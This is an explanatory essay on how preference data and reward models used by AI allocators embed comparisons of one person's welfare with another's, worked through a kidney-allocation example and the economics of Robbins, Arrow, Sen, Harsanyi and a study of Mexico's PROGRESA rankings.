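# How the preference data behind AI allocators compares one person's welfare with another's

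## What is an interpersonal comparison, and where does preference data contain one?

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement about how well one person's life goes compared with another's. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. On some scale of welfare, Ann would go from 2 to 6 if she received the kidney, and Ben would go from 5 to 10. Ann is worse off than Ben, but Ben would gain more from the kidney, 5 points rather than 4. Both of these are interpersonal comparisons, but the first is a reason to give the kidney to Ann and the second is a reason to give it to Ben.

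Hospitals, housing offices and charities increasingly leave part of such decisions to an allocator, a system that ranks or selects people for a scarce good. Some allocators are point formulas, in which a committee decides in advance how many points to give for each year on the waiting list and each expected year of survival. Others learn their weights from choices that people made between candidates. Still others are language models, which read descriptions of the candidates and name one. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that machine learning in social settings is always about dividing something limited, and their examples include loans, jobs and places in a school support programme. Allocating one kidney requires deciding whether Ann's low starting point outweighs Ben's larger gain. If the allocator learned from human choices, the people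 who made those choices have usually decided this already, though nobody asked them the question explicitly.

### Levels, gains and scales

Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person, which is close to the definition in Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023). Utility is a number that represents welfare. If Ann's utility is 2, somebody chose that number as a label for her welfare, which is a fact about her life.

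A level comparison is a judgement about which of two people is worse off. A gain comparison is a judgement about which of them would benefit more from something. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, defines both formally. In a level comparison, one person in a given situation is judged to have at least as much utility as another person in the same or a different situation. A gain comparison gives the ratio of one person's change in utility to another's, which is 4/5 for Ann and Ben. List adds another kind, which places a person above or below a zero line that means the same for everybody, such as a line between pleasure and pain.

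Which comparison the hospital needs depends on its aim. If it wants the largest total, it gives the kidney to Ben, since 2 + 10 = 12 beats 6 + 5 = 11. It only has to compare the two gains, because the patients' starting points are the same whoever gets the organ. If it wants the worst-off patient to do as well as possible, it only has to compare levels, and it chooses Ann because the lower of the two levels is then 5 instead of 2.

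Scales also differ in how much information their numbers carry. An ordinal scale records only order. Nebel's example is the Mohs scale of hardness, on which diamond's number equals topaz's plus gypsum's, though there is no sense in which diamond is as hard as the two together. A cardinal scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, also fixes the relative size of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but on both, the warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the warming from 10 °C to 15 °C.

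Even if each patient's welfare is cardinal, the two patients' scales may not share a zero or a unit. Under List's test, a comparison is meaningful only if it still holds after every rescaling that preserves the underlying information. The examples below apply a few rescalings to Ann's and Ben's welfare.

| Change to the numbers | Ann | Ben | Worse off without the kidney | Gains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
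| None | 2 → 6 | 5 → 10 | Ann | Ben |
| Square root of both patients' numbers | 1.41 → 2.45 | 2.24 → 3.16 | Ann | Ann |
| Add 10 to Ann's numbers only | 12 → 16 | 5 → 10 | Ben | Ben |
| Double Ann's numbers, then add 10 | 14 → 22 | 5 → 10 | Ben | Ann |

If the patients share a scale that is only ordinal, the square roots describe their welfare as well as the original numbers do, because taking square roots preserves every ordering. The comparison of levels still holds, but the comparison of gains doesn't. If the patients share a unit but no zero, adding 10 to Ann's numbers changes nothing meaningful, and only the comparison of gains holds. If each patient has a cardinal scale and nothing connects the two scales, the last row describes their welfare as well as the first, and neither comparison means anything. The opening example stipulated a common zero and unit, which many economists since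 the 1930s have doubted that any evidence could establish.

### From choices to scores

Preference data record which of two or more options people, called annotators, chose. The participants in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), for instance, read about pairs of patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reuses choices from this line of research, about 400 from each respondent. Five features described each patient: years of life gained from the transplant, years already spent waiting, elderly dependents, obesity and weekly working hours.

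A reward model turns such records into scores. It takes in an option and puts out a single number, and developers train it so that the options annotators chose score higher than the ones they passed over. The most common kind uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method of that name (RLHF for short) for tuning language models to human preferences. If rA and rB are the scores of options A and B, then

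P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

A hypothetical model has two weights, 0.2 for each year of life the transplant would add and 0.3 for each year of waiting. Ann would gain 10 years and has waited 7, so giving her the kidney scores 2.0 + 2.1 = 4.1. Ben would gain 14 years and has waited 1, so giving it to him scores 2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick Ann about 73 times in 100.

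In training, the developer works backwards from the choices to find the weights that make them most probable. In practice, the developer minimises the total penalty across all records, where the penalty for each record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1 in Ann's favour, the penalty is 0.31 when an annotator picks Ann and 1.31 when an annotator picks Ben. If 73 choices in 100 go to Ann, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest total penalty for that pair.

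The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 104.1 and 103.1 would predict the same choices, as Lambert notes, so the fitted scale has no natural zero. Its unit comes from how regularly annotators choose. A single choice shows only the direction of a preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how regularly the annotator makes the same choice. If an annotator picks Ann 88 times in 100, the fitted difference is 2 instead of 1, whether the annotator cares more or is only more consistent.

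The weights in a model like this contain the interpersonal comparison. If a year of waiting has a weight of 0.3 and a year of life has a weight of 0.2, one year that Ann has waited counts as much as one and a half years of life for Ben. The weights can imply this rate even if no annotator ever had it in mind.

### Judging for others and judging for oneself

Annotators who choose between Ann and Ben are judging for other people, and they make the comparison themselves. Some do so openly. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Ten gave reasons that favoured the patient who would gain most, eight appealed to urgency, and four did both. The first kind of reason is a gain comparison, and urgency is at least close to a level comparison. On two difficult pairs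 that every participant saw, the votes split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. Participants also mentioned dependents and past misconduct, so a vote for one patient is not always a judgment about that patient's welfare.

When annotators judge outcomes only for themselves, the comparison enters instead when their answers are combined. Suppose a dialysis unit can open either in the evening or in the morning, and its manager asks Ann and Ben which they would prefer. Ann prefers evenings by 2 points on her scale, and Ben prefers mornings by 1.5 points on his. Neither says anything about the other. If the manager adds the numbers, evenings win by 0.5. But Ben's preferences don't determine how much a point on his scale is worth. Doubling his numbers would represent the same preferences and put mornings ahead by 1. Counting each person's preference as one vote gives a tie. All three procedures weigh Ann's welfare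 against Ben's, even though no one has judged how the two compare.

Developers of language models rarely do this sum explicitly. Instead they pool the data, fitting one model to everybody's choices without regard to who made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains all the choices. In their analysis, a user i prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(ui(x) − ui(y)))), where ui is that user's own utility and β governs how closely choices follow it. They assume that β is the same for every user. This is a strong assumption because it means that a given gap in utility produces the same choice probabilities for Ann as for Ben, so the consistency of people's choices can be used in place of a common unit of utility.

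A rule can introduce interpersonal comparisons even if it uses only each person's own ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that a pooled Bradley–Terry model comes close to such a rule. Given unlimited data and a free score for every response, it orders responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. According to *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020), neither the Borda rule nor normalising each person's utilities before adding them formally requires interpersonal comparisons, but applying either one introduces them. Equal weights do not avoid the problem because, as Rosenfeld and Xu observe, weighting everyone alike is already a statement about how to distribute value.

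A serious argument for adding people's utilities rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this argument to motivate reward functions that sum users' utilities. Suppose that each person, and society as a whole, satisfies the standard axioms for choice under risk. Suppose also that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then social welfare has to be the sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not supply a common unit, because the axioms leave each person's zero and unit open. Someone still has to decide that one of Ann's points equals one of Ben's.

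Annotators seldom judge purely for themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers almost always ask them to assess outputs against some value such as helpfulness or harmfulness, and a person who picks the more helpful answer may well be thinking of someone else's needs. A single project can also contain both kinds of comparison. When Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their method to kidney choices, each annotator compares one patient with another, and the calculation then compares the annotators. The "welfare" they calculate is the annotators', not the patients', and it depends on how closely the trained model's decisions match those each annotator would make.

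### Three scales that may differ

When an allocator ranks Ann, the ranking involves three scales that need not match: the scale of her own welfare, the scale an annotator applies to her, and the scale in the fitted model.

An annotator who finds the thought of dialysis unbearable might put Ann at 1 without the kidney and 7 with it, and Ben at 5 and 9. He wants the organ to go where it does the most good, so he picks Ann, although Ben gains more on the patients' own numbers. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that there is much room for annotators' own views to shape such estimates. Most participants dismissed working hours after the transplant as irrelevant, but three thought they might indicate quality of life. Some took time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others as years of suffering, and others as grounds for a fair place in the queue.

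Fitting a model to people's choices changes the numbers again. Half of those participants used thresholds or other non-linear treatments of a feature. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Several cared about waiting time only once it reached five years, after the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. A model with a single weight for waiting time counts the second year as much as the seventh. Developers can add features that capture these non-linear patterns, and Wojtowicz and colleagues test this on their own data, but someone has to think of the right features first.

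The fitted score also mixes how well off a person is with how much they would gain. In the example, 4.1 is the score for giving Ann the kidney. An annotator who picked her because she is worse off and one who picked her because he thought she would gain more leave identical records for that pair, so the resulting score measures neither her welfare nor her gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends checking the model's accuracy on choices held back from training, its calibration and its behaviour in use. But even if a model predicted every held-back choice, those choices would not show whether the annotators had judged Ann's welfare correctly.

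## Why did economists doubt these comparisons, and what follows if they are ruled out?

English economists of the early twentieth century routinely compared people's welfare, mostly in arguments about tax. They started from the law of diminishing marginal utility, according to which each extra unit of something is worth less to a person the more of it they have. A rich man's last pound would then be worth less to him than to a poor man, and moving it to the poor man would raise total utility, provided production didn't suffer. Arthur Pigou used this argument to defend progressive taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics attacked this reasoning in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932).

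### What Robbins denied

Robbins accepted the law of diminishing marginal utility for a single person but objected to using it to compare two people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, asking won't settle it, since A and B may each claim to be more satisfied. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither A nor B can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that such a comparison is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

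Robbins gave the example of someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins wrote that we might call this hateful, but we could not show that it was wrong, any more than we could show that our own assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction was right. In the kidney case, the equivalent would be to multiply one patient's numbers by ten and leave the other's unchanged.

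Robbins wanted economists to state the assumption behind these comparisons openly, though many later readers took him to be saying that they should stop making them. He corrected those readers in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, where he began by promising to show "how very slender the practical implications" of the dispute were. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the comment at length. In it, Robbins describes his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and calls most political calculations that fail to treat people as equal "morally revolting". He wanted economists to say that if people have equal capacity for satisfaction, then a given transfer raises social welfare. He thought the justification for assuming equal capacity was "more ethical than scientific".

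Robbins's critics in the 1930s doubted that the line between science and ethics was as sharp as he claimed. Scarantino collects their replies in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*. Lindley Fraser argued that uncertainty about other people's satisfactions is no worse than the uncertainty in any social study. Ralph Souter pointed out that every science, including mathematics, rests on conventions. Terence Hutchison proposed in 1938 that economists define the comparison by a test of people's observable reactions to stimuli. This proposal comes closest to what developers do with preference data, but Robbins's remark about blood applies to it, because a test can yield a number for each person without showing that equal numbers mean equal satisfaction.

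Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to give policy advice without comparing people's welfare. Under the compensation test they proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Two years later, Tibor Scitovsky showed that a move from one state to another and the move back can both pass the test. In 1950, Ian Little added that recommending whatever passes is itself a value judgement. For example, if Ben is rich and Ann is poor, Ben could offer Ann enough money to make up for going without the kidney, while Ann could offer Ben very little. The test would then favour Ben because of his wealth, even if Ann would gain far more from the transplant.

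### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a society could decide if it knew only how each person ranked the options. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a social ranking and meets three conditions. First, if everybody prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts the preferred option higher. Second, the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Third, there is no dictator, meaning a person whose ranking prevails whatever the others want. Arrow proved that no such rule exists when there are at least three options and at least two people.

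The proof is short for two people. Suppose the dialysis unit from the previous section can open in the evening, the morning or the afternoon. Ann prefers evening to morning, Ben prefers morning to evening, and the rule ranks evening above morning. Now let Ann's full ranking be evening, morning, afternoon, and Ben's be morning, afternoon, evening. Both prefer morning to afternoon, so the rule must rank morning above afternoon. It already ranks evening above morning, so it must also rank evening above afternoon, although Ben prefers afternoon. By independence, the place of morning in their rankings can't affect this result, so the rule ranks evening above afternoon whenever Ann does and Ben disagrees. Repeating the step with other orders of the three slots shows that Ann's preference decides every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the rule had ranked morning above evening at the start, the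 same steps would have made Ben the dictator.

A tie between evening and morning also leads to a contradiction. With the same rankings, the tie still puts evening above afternoon, and one more step puts evening above morning.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still holds when a rule takes into account how strongly each person prefers one option to another, if each person's scale can't be compared with anyone else's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) states Sen's version of the theorem and traces it to the two free choices in a cardinal scale, the zero and the unit. Changing them can turn Ann's 2 and 6 into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. Independence allows a rule to use only information about the two options being compared, so Ann's cardinal scale adds nothing to the fact that she prefers one of them.

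### Which information a rule may use

Sen's solution was to let the rule use utility numbers, and then ask which features of those numbers represent real facts about welfare. As Nebel (2023) explains in *Ethics without numbers*, many sets of utility numbers can describe the same facts about welfare, just as kilograms and grams describe the same mass. Sen required a rule to give the same ranking for all of these sets, a condition known as informational invariance.

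The condition matters as soon as the hospital adds up welfare. On the original numbers, the total is 12 if Ben gets the kidney and 11 if Ann does, so it goes to Ben. Suppose nothing fixes the size of Ann's unit relative to Ben's. Then 4 and 12 describe her welfare as well as 2 and 6 did, and doubling her numbers must not change the hospital's choice. But her gain is now 8 and Ben's is still 5, so the total is 17 if she gets the kidney and 14 if he does, and it goes to Ann. Nothing about either patient has changed, so the hospital can't use the sum unless somebody fixes the relative size of the units.

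Adding a constant to one person's numbers does the same to a rule based on levels. Maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, favours Ann on the original numbers. If nothing fixes Ann's zero relative to Ben's, the hospital may add 10 to her numbers, which puts her at 16 with the kidney and 12 without it. The lower level is then 5 if Ann gets the kidney and 10 if Ben does, so maximin now favours Ben. Maximising the sum still favours Ben, because the total is 21 if Ann gets the kidney and 22 if he does.

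Economists have worked out which rules remain available under each assumption about what can be compared. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results for engineers who automate the allocation of resources such as road space, water and grid capacity. It draws largely on theorems by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers and by Kevin Roberts. All the rules in the table satisfy unanimity and independence, and small changes in welfare never cause abrupt changes in their rankings.

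| What can be compared across people | Changes that must not matter | Rule that survives | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same order-preserving change to everybody's numbers | Maximin, given a further condition favouring the worse off | Ann |
| Gains only | One multiplier for everybody, a separate constant for each person | A sum, possibly weighted | Ben, if the weights are equal |
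| Levels and gains | One multiplier and one constant for everybody | The average, adjusted for inequality | Depends on the adjustment |
| Neither | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Dictatorship | The dictator's choice |

Comparisons of welfare levels are enough to apply maximin, but also to apply rules based only on the best-off person or only on the median. Only maximin remains if the designer also requires that a change never makes things worse when it helps a worse-off person at the expense of a better-off one without reversing their order.

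When both levels and gains are comparable, the designer has more rules to choose from, and more to justify. One permitted rule gives a weight of γ to the lowest level and 1 − γ to the average. Giving Ann the kidney then scores 5.5 − 0.5γ, and giving it to Ben scores 6 − 4γ, so Ann gets it whenever γ is above 1/7. The hospital could not determine what γ should be by measuring the patients' welfare better.

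The last row of the table leaves only dictatorships. If the designer also requires that swapping the names of two people never changes the result, that excludes dictatorships too, and no rule is left.

The table can't be read backwards, from the rule someone chooses to the comparisons they think are possible. Nebel, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, points out that somebody can believe that welfare levels are comparable and still choose a rule that ignores them. For example, a hospital that maximises total welfare may accept that it's possible to tell who is worse off, but have decided that this shouldn't affect who gets a kidney.

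### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem, the previous section's main argument for adding people's utilities, seems to avoid the problem because its conditions don't appear to compare one person's gain with another's. Greaves gives three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. They concern lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability.

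1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The axioms give each person a cardinal scale. Suppose that, for Ann, a half-working kidney is exactly as good as an even chance of a full transplant or continued dialysis. If dialysis is 2 on her scale and the transplant is 6, the half-working kidney must be 4. Numbers found this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the mathematician and the economist who developed the method.

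Harsanyi proved that under these conditions overall good can be written, up to a constant, as

W = a·u(Ann) + b·u(Ben),

where a and b are positive. The reason is that a lottery's value, both for each person and overall, is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. The third condition makes overall value depend only on the individuals' values. A quantity that depends only on theirs and averages in the same way has to be a weighted sum of them.

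But the three conditions do not determine the weights. Giving Ann the kidney adds 4a to the total and giving it to Ben adds 5b, so Ann gets it only if a is more than 1.25 times b. Any pair of positive weights meets all three conditions, because the conditions concern each person's own ranking, the overall ranking and cases in which nobody loses. They don't settle this case, in which either Ann or Ben must lose. Multiplying Ann's utilities by a and Ben's by b beforehand removes the weights from the formula, but the comparison is then built into the utilities.

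Greaves mentions later versions of the theorem that reach an unweighted sum by adding an anonymity condition, under which it doesn't matter who has which utilities. Anonymity is an attractive principle, but swapping Ann's and Ben's numbers treats them alike only if the same number represents the same welfare for both.

Critics have also questioned the first condition. If a hospital thinks that giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the axioms imply that tossing a coin to decide is no better than giving it to Ann outright. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

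Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different problem, which would arise even if Ann were the only patient. Harsanyi's numbers come from rankings of lotteries, and they need not measure how much welfare an outcome contains. Suppose each patient's welfare is the square root of the von Neumann–Morgenstern number. Each patient's ranking of outcomes stays the same, but Ann's gain is now 1.04 and Ben's is 0.93. Helping Ben therefore gives the larger sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while helping Ann gives the larger sum of welfare. On this view, Harsanyi's proof is about adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians wanted to add welfare.

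Greaves defends Harsanyi. The objection depends on "well-being" having already referred to a quantity whose differences had definite ratios, which Harsanyi's numbers could then match or fail to match. She argues that before decision theory the word was probably indeterminate between several such quantities. People could say that one outcome was better for Ann than another, but their use of the word did not settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to choose a precise meaning and ask whether utilitarianism, in that sense, was true. Sen had replied to Harsanyi that his own welfare numbers reflected introspection. Greaves finds this reply insufficient, but she also rejects the view that a quantity has meaning only if somebody can measure it.

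Greaves's argument is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi confused two clearly defined quantities. It helps a hospital less, because the hospital could still give the kidney to different patients depending on how it makes "welfare" precise. The argument also doesn't connect Ann's scale with Ben's. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted sum, and sets that problem aside. Harsanyi hoped to ground the comparison in extended preferences, such as a preference for being Ann after a transplant over being Ben on dialysis, but these are not part of the theorem.

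### Can a rule do without comparisons?

Arrow, Sen and many of their successors once held that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Baccelli notes that most specialists now reject this claim, because several well-known rules don't assume that welfare is comparable and still meet all of Arrow's conditions except independence.

One of them, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's numbers so that the worst option is 0 and the best is 1, and then adds them. Doubling Ann's numbers beforehand therefore has no effect. With only two options, Ann and Ben each score 1 for getting the kidney and 0 for missing out, so the options tie. Now add an option that nobody would choose, in which both patients lose their dialysis and their original numbers fall to 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben. After rescaling, giving Ann the kidney scores 1 for her and 0.5 for Ben, while giving it to Ben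 scores 0.2 for her and 1 for him. Ann wins by 1.5 to 1.2, although nothing about either transplant has changed. Hall and colleagues warn that rules of this kind are open to manipulation, since a designer can change the result by changing an option that will never be used.

The Borda count gives each option a point for every option a person ranks below it. It ignores how much each person gains, and it produces a tie between Ann and Ben both before and after the third option appears.

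Baccelli also describes a rule that keeps independence. It requires each person's welfare to be positive and to have a natural zero, so that it makes sense to call Ann three times as well off as before, even if nobody can compare her unit with Ben's. The hospital then multiplies the two welfare levels instead of adding them. Ann's transplant gives 6 × 5 = 30 and Ben's gives 2 × 10 = 20, so Ann gets the transplant, because it would triple her welfare from 2 to 6 but only double Ben's from 5 to 10. Doubling Ann's numbers changes the products to 60 and 40, and she still gets it.

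All three rules still compare the patients in some respect. Relative utilitarianism compares each person's gain as a share of the distance between that person's best and worst options, and the product rule compares proportional changes. Baccelli counts both as comparisons of welfare, which the structure of each person's own scale makes possible. The Borda count compares numbers of options, which he does not regard as welfare. He therefore revises the old claim to say that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of welfare or of some other information about individuals. He thinks dropping independence works because it allows these comparisons.

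The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered a claim of this kind and thought it might not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator means comparing people in some way. It may indeed have little content as a theorem about all possible rules, but it is more useful to someone examining an allocator, who can ask which quantity the system treats as equal across people and whether there is any reason to do so. For instance, a rule that equates Ann's whole range with Ben's gives them the same maximum influence even if Ann faces death and Ben a mild inconvenience.

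Nebel raises a more fundamental objection, to invariance itself. If everyone's utilities double in a table, either everyone has become twice as well off or the unit has become half as large. The standard framework contains only the numbers, which are the same in both cases, so the social ranking must be the same too. But someone who gives priority to the badly off might reasonably rank the options differently if everyone's life had really improved. Nebel replaces the numbers with the levels of welfare they are supposed to represent. In this framework, the invariance conditions no longer follow from assumptions about what can be measured or compared, and Arrow's impossibility can be escaped. Nebel grants that a theory satisfying the principle behind those conditions is preferable, other things equal, but thinks the principle can reasonably be rejected.

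This weakens the inference from "nobody can compare Ann's unit with Ben's" to "no acceptable rule exists". But if the choice of Ann's unit is arbitrary, a hospital still can't defend its decision with the calculation of 11 against 12, which depends on that choice. In Nebel's framework, the hospital could instead rank pairs of lives directly, for example by placing the pair in which only Ann gets a transplant above the pair in which only Ben does. Somebody would have to supply that ranking, and for a single kidney, the ranking would be the decision the hospital was trying to reach.

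### What is left for an allocator

Suppose a hospital refuses to compare its patients' welfare at all. It can still follow unanimity. Giving the kidney to Ann or Ben is better than throwing it away, since one of them gains and the other loses nothing. If the hospital had two organs, each a better match for a different patient, it could give each patient the better match. But Ann and Ben both want the only kidney, so unanimity can't determine which of them should get it. The same problem arises with a hundred patients who all want the same organ.

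Hall and colleagues suggest another rule for designers who can't verify how people's scales relate. The designer sets a fixed benchmark, such as no service at all, and chooses the option with the largest product of people's gains over it. This works for water or electricity, where everybody can receive some. When there is only one kidney and the benchmark is no transplant, at least one patient gains nothing, so the product is zero whoever gets the kidney.

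A lottery keeps the product above zero. If Ann receives the kidney with probability p, the expected gains are 4p for her and 5(1 − p) for Ben, and their product is 20p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half. Doubling Ann's numbers changes the 20 to 40, but the best p is still one half, as it is for any positive gains. Under this rule, the hospital should toss a coin, however much more one patient stands to gain.

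The hospital could rank patients by something other than welfare, such as years on the waiting list. This avoids the problem of units because a year is the same length for everybody, and the hospital can defend a queue as taking turns. But a queue doesn't give a patient priority for being sicker or for standing to benefit more. If the hospital counts waiting time because long waits mean more suffering, it is still comparing welfare, using years as the measure.

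An allocator can't rank patients by need or benefit without comparing their welfare. If such comparisons are ruled out, it can still reject options that are worse for everyone, then choose among the rest by lottery.

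## What does a choice between two people say about their welfare?

A hospital that is willing to compare its patients' welfare could try to learn the comparison from annotators. An annotator who gives the only kidney to Ann has judged that her transplant matters more than Ben's would. This depends on how much each patient would gain, but also on each patient's welfare weight, which is how much the annotator counts a unit of that patient's gain. If he multiplies the two, he picks Ann when

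Ann's weight × Ann's gain > Ben's weight × Ben's gain.

His choice shows which product is larger, but many combinations of weight and gain give the same product. For instance, doubling Ann's weight and halving her gain leaves her product unchanged. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't show which is right. The table gives three explanations for the same choice.

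| Why the annotator picks Ann | Ann's weight × gain | Ben's weight × gain | News that would remove Ann's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gains more | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Her gain is only 4 |
| She gains less but is worse off | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | She is as well off as Ben |
| They gain the same but she is more deserving | 1.2 × 5 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Ben's drinking didn't cause his illness |

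Ann leads by 1 in every row, so a Bradley–Terry model with these products as scores predicts the same choices from all three explanations. But the explanations differ in which new facts would change the ranking, as the last column shows. A developer who has only the choices doesn't know which of those facts should change it.

The second row is an example of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to somebody worse off. Parfit (1997) introduces the idea with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines being the father of one healthy child and one ill child. The family can move to a suburb, which the healthy child would enjoy, or to a city where the ill child can get treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives Parfit's numbers. In the suburb the healthy child's welfare is 25 and the ill child's is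 9, while in the city they are 20 and 10. Parfit suggests that helping the ill child may be more urgent even though the benefit is smaller. On these numbers, the father should choose the city only if he counts a unit of welfare for the ill child more than five times as much as a unit for the healthy child. But a neighbour who saw the family move to the city couldn't infer that he did, because he might have expected the treatment to help by more than one point.

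The third row can apply even when the two people have equal needs and would benefit equally. Arneson's *Prioritarianism* contrasts utilitarians, who give equal benefits equal moral value no matter who receives them, with people who think the deserving should have priority.

The identification problem arises when someone infers values from choices, but not when someone builds an allocator from stated values. Rosenfeld and Xu, for example, recommend that developers maximise the average of each person's utility multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. That planner knows both the utility and the weight.

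### Measuring the gains separately

If a researcher can separately measure how much each person gains, the choices may reveal the weight given to each person's welfare. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, tried this with a government's ranking of households. They point out that a policy favouring the poor could reflect a higher weight on the poor if everybody gains the same, equal weights if the poor gain more, or even a higher weight on the rich if the poor gain much more.

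The ranking came from PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico's government began in 1997. It paid households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they went to the doctor regularly or kept their children in school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on factors such as income, occupation, housing and indigenous language.

Officials introduced the programme in stages, which provided the evidence on gains. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Comparing similar households in the two groups estimates the programme's effect on such households. Björkegren and colleagues used 6,642 households that had both a young child and a school-age child, and looked at consumption per person, young children's sick days and missed school days.

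They first estimated each household's gain with a causal forest, which averages many decision trees, each sorting households into groups that the programme affected differently. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 14% and reduced sick days by 0.18 per young child, with almost no effect on school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

The second step gave each household a score:

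weight × (gain in log consumption + value of health gain + value of schooling gain + C).

C is a constant for the programme's value apart from its measured effects. Each of five characteristics raises or lowers the weight by a fixed percentage. A ranking version of the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the government's list. Every score is first divided by the amount of noise. The chance that a given household is ranked next is then the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all households still to be ranked. With two households left, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers looked for the weights, outcome values and constant that made the actual ranking most probable.

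A 2021 survey asked 315 Mexican residents from an online panel which characteristics the government should consider, and the five they named most often were used in the model. Respondents also chose between payments to two households that differed in one characteristic. A respondent who sees no difference between 100 pesos for an indigenous household and 94 pesos for a similar non-indigenous one gives the indigenous household a relative weight of 0.94, which was close to the median answer.

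| Characteristic | Effect on priority in the ranking | Effect on weight, after allowing for gains | Effect on weight in the residents' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +47% | −12% | −6% |
| 1% more income | −0.25% | −0.14% | −0.20% |
| One more person | +14% | +5.7% | +1.6% |
| Head of household a year older | −2.3% | −1.0% | +0.4% |

The government ranked indigenous households higher than similar households, but they gained so much more from the programme that the ranking is consistent with a lower weight on their welfare. Equal weights would have multiplied their priority by about 4.2 instead of 1.5. Given the standard error, the reduction in weight is roughly between 4% and 19%. Under the new poverty score that the government adopted in 2003, the estimate is instead a 1.5% higher weight, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

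Other estimates are less certain. The weight on households whose head had finished high school is 33% lower, but only about one head in 200 had done so. The residents' weights differ significantly from the policy's only for age, but the errors are so large that this agreement is weak support for either set. On children's outcomes, residents valued preventing a sick day at 34% of a day's consumption, while the best estimate from the ranking is minus 8%. Read literally, the negative value would mean that Mexican officials wanted children to be ill, which seems implausible.

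A more likely explanation is that officials weren't ranking households by expected gain. They designed the score to identify poor households, before the evaluation had shown who would benefit most. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights can differ from policymakers' real preferences when policymakers are wrong about a programme's effects. So the lower weight on indigenous households fairly describes what the ranking did but is poor evidence of what anyone intended.

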